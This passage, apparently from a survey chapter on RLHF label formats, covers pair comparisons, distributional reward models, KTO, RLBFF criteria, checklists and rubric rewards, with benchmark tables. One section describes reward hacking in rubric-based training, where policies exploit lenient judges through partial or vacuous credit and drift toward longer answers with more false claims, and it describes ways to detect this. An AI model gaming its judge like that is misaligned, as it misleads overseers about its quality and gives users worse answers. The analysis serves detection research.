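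The clearer pair's margin must exceed the less clear pair's margin, m_w. The method treats m_w as a fixed number because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the preference in the less clear pair. For stability, it takes m_w from a slowly updated copy of the policy and limits it to between 0 and 10.

These labels were derived from UltraFeedback's scores, which were then discarded. Pairs were chosen for comparison by either random or iterative sampling. Random sampling caused the clearest pairs to appear most often on the winning side. Iterative sampling gave every pair the same number of comparisons with less clear pairs. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback judged the comparison with plain DPO.

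| Method | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 11.7% | 71.2% |
| Fixed lead of 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% | 71.2% |
| Lead equal to the score gap | 61.3% | 12.4% | 71.9% |
| Loss weighted by the score gap | 53.7% | 11.0% | 72.1% |
| Pair comparisons, iterative | 57.8% | 12.3% | 80.0% |
| Pair comparisons, random | 62.4% | 14.2% | 71.1% |

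Random sampling did slightly better than using the scores, which is encouraging for a format that needs no scale. Training the other methods for twice as long, to match random sampling's number of updates, didn't close the gap. Iterative sampling led to far more accurate preference predictions but worse answers, another case where accuracy is a poor guide to how good the policy is.

When GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for 5,000 preferences, it agreed with the order of the score gaps 75.4% of the time. Random sampling then won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the score gap won 56.9%. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how reliably people could make such judgements or how long they would take to read four responses.

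The paper also reports a 17-point advantage over the score gap with 7,500 preferences, but that result used at least four pair comparisons per preference, and so at least four times as many updates. With one comparison per preference and the same amount of training, random sampling scored 57% and the score gap 60%. Extra training may explain much of the advantage on small datasets.

Chittepu and colleagues then flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the pair-comparison labels at random. Win rates fell for both sampling methods, which suggests that the labels had helped. The accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly, even at 50%, where the labels carry no information, so its 80% accuracy probably came from the choice of pairs to compare.

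In a second test, the researchers made label flips more likely when two pairs were similarly clear. As they increased this noise, the win rate for random sampling rose from 56% to 59%, which they take as evidence of robustness. But at the highest noise setting, even two pairs whose score gaps differ by 4 points get the right label only 56% of the time. If nearly random labels work as well as good ones, the labels can't have been adding much in that experiment. That is hard to reconcile with the losses from random flips.

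### Predicting a spread of scores

All of these methods still give each response a single reward. A small gap between two rewards could mean that everyone finds the responses equal or that people are sharply divided, and some people may strongly disagree even when the gap is large. Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluating them on 500 unseen pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

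The earlier regression model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, gave contested pairs an average score gap of 1.22, nearly as large as the 1.57 for agreed pairs. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it, but only 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training on every annotator's label made the models generally less confident. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the Bradley–Terry model's average probability for its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%, but the model still couldn't identify the contested pairs.

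Their alternative predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. The difference between two responses' rewards then has a normal distribution, which the researchers divide into ranges. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the labels annotators gave. It also accounts for how one person's judgements of two similar responses tend to be correlated.

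Suppose response A's mean reward is 0.5 higher than B's and the two rewards vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts 49% ties, 50% preferences for A and 1% for B. If both are 1, it predicts 26% ties, 50% preferences for A and 24% for B. A Bradley–Terry model would assign both cases the same reward gap.

Another model, trained for HelpSteer2, predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5. It can distinguish a response that everyone rates 3 from one that half rate 1 and half rate 5.

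The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting individual choices and its AUROC for detecting contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random uncontested one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
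| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by 0.16 over the standard models on each dataset. But the standard models scored below 0.5, so the distributional models beat random guessing by only 0.12 and 0.15. That margin is enough to choose pairs for a person to check, but not to sort them automatically.

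The third row is the earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learns only from which response won. Accuracy and detection were both higher with ties and strength added, but Zhang and colleagues also changed how the method treats similar responses, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues used the 1-to-5 model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. For 21 of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Removing such prompts would make the benchmark fairer to models that refuse more often. The researchers did not train a policy on distributional rewards, leaving that to future work.

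A spread shows that people disagree but not which preferences go together. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a collection of reward functions, each with its own policy. If 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer, about 60% of the reward functions should prefer it too. The method doesn't require a record of who gave each label. A developer would still have to decide which policy answers which user.

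### When strength is also a matter of taste

Strength labels are subjective too. One annotator may write "much better" where another writes "slightly better", and Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that people who agree on the winner can still give inconsistent scores. Asking annotators which of two pairs shows the stronger preference removes the scale, but their judgements still depend on what they care about, for example on whether they mind a factual slip in one answer more than a rude tone in another.

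Strength labels can indicate reliability even though they are subjective. In the small repeat test described earlier, people stuck to their choice more often after saying "much better" than after saying "slightly better". If a larger sample shows the same difference, a team can use strength to decide how much to trust a label, even if annotators don't all mean the same thing by "much better". Comparing each label with the same annotator's usual answers would remove some of the differences in how people use the scale, as long as the annotators saw similar material.

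For contested pairs, strength labels give more influence to people who express themselves forcefully, which is a problem in some cases and desirable in others. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students find the extra information slightly annoying and 20% benefit greatly. If "slightly" counts once and "much" counts three times, the weighted votes are 0.8 against 0.6, and the reward for leaving the grant out falls from 1.39 to 0.29. The majority still wins because annotators can't record a benefit 20 times as large on a three-point scale. A wider scale would let them, but it would also let an annotator who exaggerates outvote several who don't.

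A team can check whether strength labels are worth collecting by shuffling them among pairs, leaving the winners unchanged, and training again. If the policy does as well with shuffled strengths, the annotators' extra effort did not improve it.

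## Good-or-bad labels and yes-or-no questions about a single response

A team can ask people for less information than strength labels require by having them judge one response at a time. In the simplest version, an annotator or user marks a response as good or bad, as with a thumbs-up button. In a more specific version, they judge whether the response meets a stated criterion, such as "answers in the user's language". Developers have trained good models with both kinds of label, but there is much less evidence that either makes people's judgements less subjective.

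A good-or-bad label still depends on each person's standards, even though neither version has a rating scale on which annotators can drift. Two readers may both prefer the short necklace answer to the long one, but one may approve of both answers and the other of neither. The format has one advantage for contested pairs, which is that a reader who only slightly prefers the short answer can approve of both, and those labels don't train the model to make the long one less probable.

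### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) for good-or-bad labels. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let r be a response's log-ratio, as in DPO, and let z be the reference point. The losses are

Good response: L = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

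Bad response: L = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

where λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") responses. Training raises r for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. With β at 0.1, z at 2, r at 5 and both weights at 1, the loss is 0.43 if the label is "good" and 0.57 if it is "bad".

DPO compares each response with the other one in its pair. KTO has no second response, so it compares each response with a baseline, z, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, or the KL divergence from the reference model. Sampling those responses would be slow, so the training program estimates z by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 5, 3, 1 and −1, the estimate is 2. If the average is negative, the program sets z to zero.

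The reference point discourages changes that ignore the prompt. If the policy makes all polite text more probable, the log-ratios rise for good, polite responses but also for polite responses paired with the wrong prompts, so r − z hardly changes. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what makes a response good for its own prompt.

Users may click one of thumbs-up and thumbs-down far more often than the other, so the weights have to correct for the imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good labels between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 1,000 good labels and 10,000 bad ones, each bad label would have a weight (λ_U) of 1 and each good label a weight (λ_D) between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest giving the bad labels more total weight than the good ones.

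Rebalancing also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the rarer label. Suppose 10,000 responses are good, 1,000 are bad, and random errors flip 10% of the labels. Then 1,900 responses are labeled "bad", but 1,000 of them are good. Balancing the totals gives each "bad" label about three to five times the weight of a "good" one, although more than half of the "bad" labels are wrong.

### Labels that stop counting

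KTO's loss has the same shape as the sigmoid loss described earlier. For a response marked good, let u = β(r − z). The label's weight falls as u moves away from zero in either direction, and at u = −5 it is about 3% of its maximum.

A response with an extreme implicit reward therefore stops influencing training, which protects the policy from some mislabelled data. If the policy has learned from other examples that Canberra is Australia's capital, a thumbs-up on "Sydney" will have little effect. As with the sigmoid loss, random label flips only rescale KTO's loss, provided the flips are equally common among good and bad responses, the two weights are equal and the reference point is fixed.

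The protection takes time to develop. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so a flipped label counts as much as a correct one. With β at 0.1, u reaches −5 only when a response's log-ratio is 50 below the reference point. When the log-ratio is 5 below, the label still has 94% of its maximum weight.

KTO can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn. Suppose most responses that contradict the user are bad, but a few rightly correct a false belief. The policy may learn to avoid contradicting the user in general, and the "good" labels on those few responses then lose their influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a smaller β and more passes over the data. They expect DPO to do better than KTO when the preference data contain little noise and few preferences that contradict each other.

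Sincere minority views can lose influence in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO with equal weights resolves contradictory feedback in the majority's favour, which conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also suggest that cheap good-or-bad labels make it easier to collect feedback from under-represented groups and train separate models for them.

### How KTO compares with DPO

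In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the SFT version of Zephyr, for one pass over UltraFeedback. For KTO, they split each preference pair, marking the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. The table gives scores on school maths (GSM8K), a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BBH), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
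|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |
| KTO with DPO's log σ in its loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, and by 10 points when KTO saw only one response from each pair. The last row suggests that the shape of the loss matters, because most of the advantage disappears with log σ, which lets strongly contradicted labels keep their influence. But Ethayarajh and colleagues did not flip any labels in this test, so the result doesn't show that ignoring wrong labels caused the gain. DPO barely improved on SFT here, which makes it a weak baseline.

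KTO's advantage over DPO was smaller when GPT-4 judged chat responses. Mistral-7B, trained on a public set of conversations called OpenAssistant, had a win rate against the dataset's own responses of 60.0% with DPO, 65.2% with KTO and 63.1% with KTO using one response per prompt. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the single-response version's lead over DPO could be due to chance. With Llama-7B, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

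All these labels came from preference datasets. The researchers call marking every rejected response as bad "a naive assumption", since the rejected response may also be good. The results show that KTO can learn from one bit per response, but not how well it learns from people's actual thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

In later comparisons, KTO has a smaller lead over DPO or no clear lead. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) drew its training data from one set of programs, giving DPO pairs of passing and failing programs and KTO single programs labeled pass or fail. KTO scored higher on five of the seven reported measures and DPO on two, but no gap exceeded 1.2 points. *Bathys* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, reports that KTO gave a better and more stable model than DPO, with the caveat that this compares two training recipes,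 because the methods used the same source data in different forms. Neither comparison tests how careless or contested human labels affect KTO.

### From written comments to named criteria

A thumbs-down doesn't show what is wrong with a response. Wang and colleagues give the example of online votes. On some Reddit forums the top comment is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it is usually the most correct. A model trained on both would learn an unknown mixture of humour and accuracy. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF), therefore labels each response as meeting or failing a named criterion.

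They could find no dataset of such labels and made one from HelpSteer3-Feedback. It has 40,821 prompts with two responses each, and up to three people wrote a paragraph about each response. Wang and colleagues processed these comments in five steps:

1. A language model listed the criteria in each comment, quoted the words that supported each one, and recorded "yes", "no" or "partially".
2. A text-matching program removed the 2.2% of criteria whose quotations did not plausibly come from the comment.
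3. The researchers dropped "helpfulness" because it stood for overall quality.
4. They dropped the 13.8% of criteria with the answer "partially", since people may mean anything from 10% to 90% by it.
5. They kept a criterion only if every other annotator of that response had mentioned a similar one, according to a model that measures similarity of meaning.

The last step cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the matches from different annotators. The remaining criteria contained 1,414 different phrases, most often about clarity, accuracy and relevance.

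The consensus filter removes opinions as well as errors. If only one of three annotators complained that an answer was patronising, the filter dropped that complaint. Wang and colleagues describe matching the criteria but don't mention checking that the annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer. Three annotators may all discuss clarity but disagree about whether the response is clear.

Three volunteers checked 126 extracted criteria against the original comments and accepted 88.9% of them by majority vote. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.447), although kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same. The check measured how accurately the language model extracted criteria from the comments, not whether the comments were right.

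The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a criterion, then predicts "yes" or "no". Its reward is

r = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, the reward is 0. At 90% it is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. A positive reward always means the model gives the response a better than even chance of meeting the criterion, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward has no meaningful zero.

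Because the reward is a log-odds, it grows quickly as the probability of "yes" nears certainty. Raising that probability from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the reward, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Wang and colleagues consider the extra weight on clear successes and failures an advantage. This weighting also means that a policy can gain a lot of reward by making an already confident reward model slightly more confident, whether or not the response improves.

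### What caused RLBFF's gains

Wang and colleagues compared their reward model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. Both started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, mostly measure whether a reward model prefers the correct response. Two further versions help separate the possible causes of the gain.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
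|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One criterion in training and testing: helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many criteria in training, only "accuracy of information" in testing | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many criteria in training, a suitable one for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full method beat Bradley–Terry by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. Choosing a criterion for each part of the test accounts for 1.7 of those points on RM-Bench and 5.4 on JudgeBench. With "accuracy of information" as the only test criterion, the model led by 2 points on JudgeBench.

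The choice of criterion can also reveal part of the answer. RM-Bench has safety prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. Wang and colleagues used "safety compliance" as the criterion for the first kind and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the second, so the criterion itself indicates which behaviour to favour. The Bradley–Terry model, which had to infer this from the prompt, scored 91.4 on safety, compared with 96.9 for the full method and 92.2 for the version with a fixed test criterion.

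For JudgeBench's reasoning problems, the criterion was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to reasoning. The researchers may have chosen it by trying several criteria and keeping one that scored well. They describe the criteria only as the best match for each part of the benchmark.

The single-criterion model used only responses that all three annotators agreed were helpful or all agreed were unhelpful. Its small lead over Bradley–Terry may therefore come from cleaner data, the yes-or-no format or both. In the full method, making the consensus filter looser or stricter changed the JudgeBench score by up to four points. A looser filter kept 95,000 examples and gave a score of 72.3, while a stricter one kept 11,000 and gave 73.7. A Bradley–Terry model trained on similarly filtered data would have shown how much the criteria add.

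The gains also depended on model size. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the full method beat Bradley–Terry by only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

Wang and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B. Its Arena Hard v2 score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with RLBFF, and to 47.5 with rewards from the Bradley–Terry model. But the RLBFF run used a second reward model, which reasons step by step before answering and took 512 node-hours to train, compared with 30 for the Bradley–Terry model. The 8.1-point difference therefore reflects both the use of named criteria and a more powerful reward model.

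To test criteria other than correctness, the researchers built PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs in which one response meets a criterion and the other fails it. The full method scored 91.6%. The Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5%, even though it never saw the criterion. On these pairs, the response that meets the criterion is usually also the one people would prefer overall. The benchmark includes only judgements on which all three annotators agreed, so it doesn't test how the method handles contested criteria.

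### Checklists written for each prompt

RLBFF takes its criteria from people's comments. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which uses no human judgements. Four small models first answer each prompt, with varying success. A 72-billion-parameter model then lists the ways a response could fail, turns them into yes-or-no questions and rates each question's importance from 0 to 100.

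The checklist for a request to translate a greeting into Spanish covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete. Without a checklist, the large model gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

In training, the policy writes two responses to each of 130,000 prompts. The large model scores every item from 0 to 100, and averaging 25 such scores reduces noise. If a short program can check an item, such as the number of commas, the program's result counts for half of that item's score. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen one in a preference pair for DPO, so the graded answers to yes-or-no questions end up as ordinary hard labels.

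The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models, and "judge without a checklist" means that the same large model grades each response as a whole. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether responses satisfy detailed instructions, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

| Source of the DPO labels | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
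|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The paper's title is too broad. Checklists did best on the tests of detailed instructions, which resemble checklists, but Skywork did better on both general chat tests. The comparison with the same judge is more informative. Adding a checklist improved all four scores, and the checking programs were only part of the reason. Without them, the FollowBench score was 73.8, still 3.5 points above the judge's score without a checklist.

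Checklists can also leave out something important. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added a requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist, that the response address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone. They also warn that the method is no substitute for safety training. On RewardBench's safety questions, checklist scores picked the better response 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

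Scoring took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut that time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a weighted checklist. Since 2025, many researchers have used rubrics to reward a policy directly during reinforcement learning. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not. The reward, which runs from 0 to 1, is the weight of the wanted properties that are present plus the weight of the unwanted ones that are absent, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

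*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reward using the same judge and 7,500 prompts. The judge either rated each response from 1 to 10, compared it with a reference answer by GPT-4o, or rated it from 1 to 10 with a rubric for that prompt. The table gives averages over six scores from five benchmarks.

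| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Rating | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Rating with a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |

Rubrics clearly beat plain ratings but did only about as well as comparisons. With Llama, the rubric did better on creative writing and the comparison did better on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues had the judge give one overall rating after reading the rubric, so these results don't measure the effect of separate yes-or-no answers.

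### How policies exploit rubrics

Reinforcement learning exploits a judge's mistakes on individual criteria just as it exploits a reward model's mistakes on whole responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a rubric score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training goes wrong when the bias term grows. Narrow questions might reduce the noise, but that would leave any bias for the policy to exploit.

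In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the training judge's newly given credit three frontier models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Medical, rejected share of new credit | Science, rejected share of new credit |
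|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 mistakes into groups. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. Splitting compound criteria into single questions should help with the first group, but the other two require a more careful judge.

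*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure called vacuous credit, in which the judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice even when the response lacks the content the criterion requires.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

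Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to checking correctness or avoiding faults. During training, the policy met more of the presence criteria and slightly fewer of the criteria for correctness and avoiding faults, while its responses grew longer and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent this. The verdicts came from language models, and some readers may like the longer answers.

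Teams can check for exploitation by grading saved copies of the policy with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. If one judge is more lenient by a constant amount, the two score curves stay the same distance apart. A growing gap suggests the policy is learning to exploit the training judge.

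Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. The policy answers each prompt with the rubric provided, and the check measures how much less probable those answers become without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure closely followed the reward from the frontier models and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it wasn't useful for deciding when to stop.

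### Whether narrower questions produce more agreement

One argument for criteria is that people who disagree about which answer is better may still agree on whether each one is concise or accurate. Several studies have measured agreement on such criteria, with mixed results.

*MATRI* (2026) had three maternal-health experts rate answers from a health assistant. Agreement on communication quality was low, both among the experts and between them and an automated judge. On medical correctness, the experts agreed with each other more than with the judge. A criterion about something like tone can therefore be as subjective as an overall preference.

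Detailed wording doesn't always make annotators agree. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a second annotator applied rubrics that a colleague had written with community members. The two annotators' agreement varied widely between artefacts and was especially low for guide canes. Some criteria were too vague, and the annotators' own interpretations also affected how they applied the rubrics.

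In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics and comparisons with the same group of 51 practising lawyers. The lawyers assessed work on 30 legal tasks, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. A language model had written each piece at one of three intended quality levels.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher intended quality wins | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
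| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Comparisons were faster and matched the intended order far better. About three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons between quality levels were ties, which means many rubric questions didn't distinguish better work from worse.

Length explains part of this result. The excellent piece was almost always longer than the weaker one, so a lawyer could have picked it by length alone. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker pieces to be longer than the excellent ones and repeated 300 comparisons. The excellent piece's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of its original advantage was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more, but the study doesn't show that comparisons measure quality better in general.

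It also provides no evidence that rubrics produce unusually high agreement. Several lawyers scored the same piece on 206 occasions, and the reliability of their rubric scores was 0.442. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.428. Both figures indicate moderate agreement, but we can't use them to rank the two formats because the tasks and statistics differ.

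Language models agree much more on individual criteria. GPT-5 matched the majority verdict of Mahmoud and colleagues' three frontier models on more than 92% of criteria. That agreement may reflect habits the models share. When compared with human graders, the same three models had F1 scores of only 79 to 81 out of 100, where F1 combines missed and false detections. Human graders match each other about as well.

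A rubric's total score can be unreliable even when the judge answers each question correctly most of the time. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and the better response meets four while the other meets three of those four. If the judge gets each answer wrong 10% of the time at random, the better response scores higher in 66% of cases, ties in 26% and loses in 8%. Breaking ties at random would give the wrong winner 21% of the time, about twice the error rate on each question.

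A direct test would have the same people judge the same responses both on each criterion and by overall preference, and repeat some of those judgments. Researchers could then check whether people agree more on each criterion than on the overall preference, and whether the criteria they agree on are the ones that matter to readers.

### Choosing and weighting the criteria

Raters who agree on whether a response meets each criterion could still disagree about how much each one matters. Suppose a rubric for the necklace question has two items: "compares at least three factors" and "takes fewer than 100 words". Raters would agree that the long response meets the first criterion and the short response meets the second.

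| Weights for comparing factors and for brevity | Long response | Short response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The original disagreement is now about how much weight each criterion should get. Adding a third criterion, such as "recommends one of the two metals", could change the result again. In RLCF, a language model generates the questions and sets their weights. For one prompt about the fire service, it gave conciseness a weight of 75 and covering several effects a weight of 80, but a reader in a hurry might reverse those weights.

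Such conflicts are common in expert judgements. *SurveyLens* (2026) had experts compare automatically written research surveys separately on outline, content and references. Their preferences on outline and content matched 69.4% of the time, and those on content and references 55.6% of the time. When preferences conflict, the overall winner can depend on how much weight each aspect gets.

People can still agree that some rubrics are better than others. When the *SurveyLens* experts chose among three rubrics, they picked the one tailored to their discipline 85.3% of the time. That supports asking the intended users to help write the criteria, but it doesn't show that they would agree on the weights.

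Keeping the criteria separate at least makes these choices visible. A developer can weight the criteria differently for users who want short answers and users who want detail, without collecting the yes-or-no answers again. Before training, a team can also recalculate the scores under several plausible sets of weights. If the preferred response changes with the weights, collecting more labels on the same criteria won't settle which response to favour.
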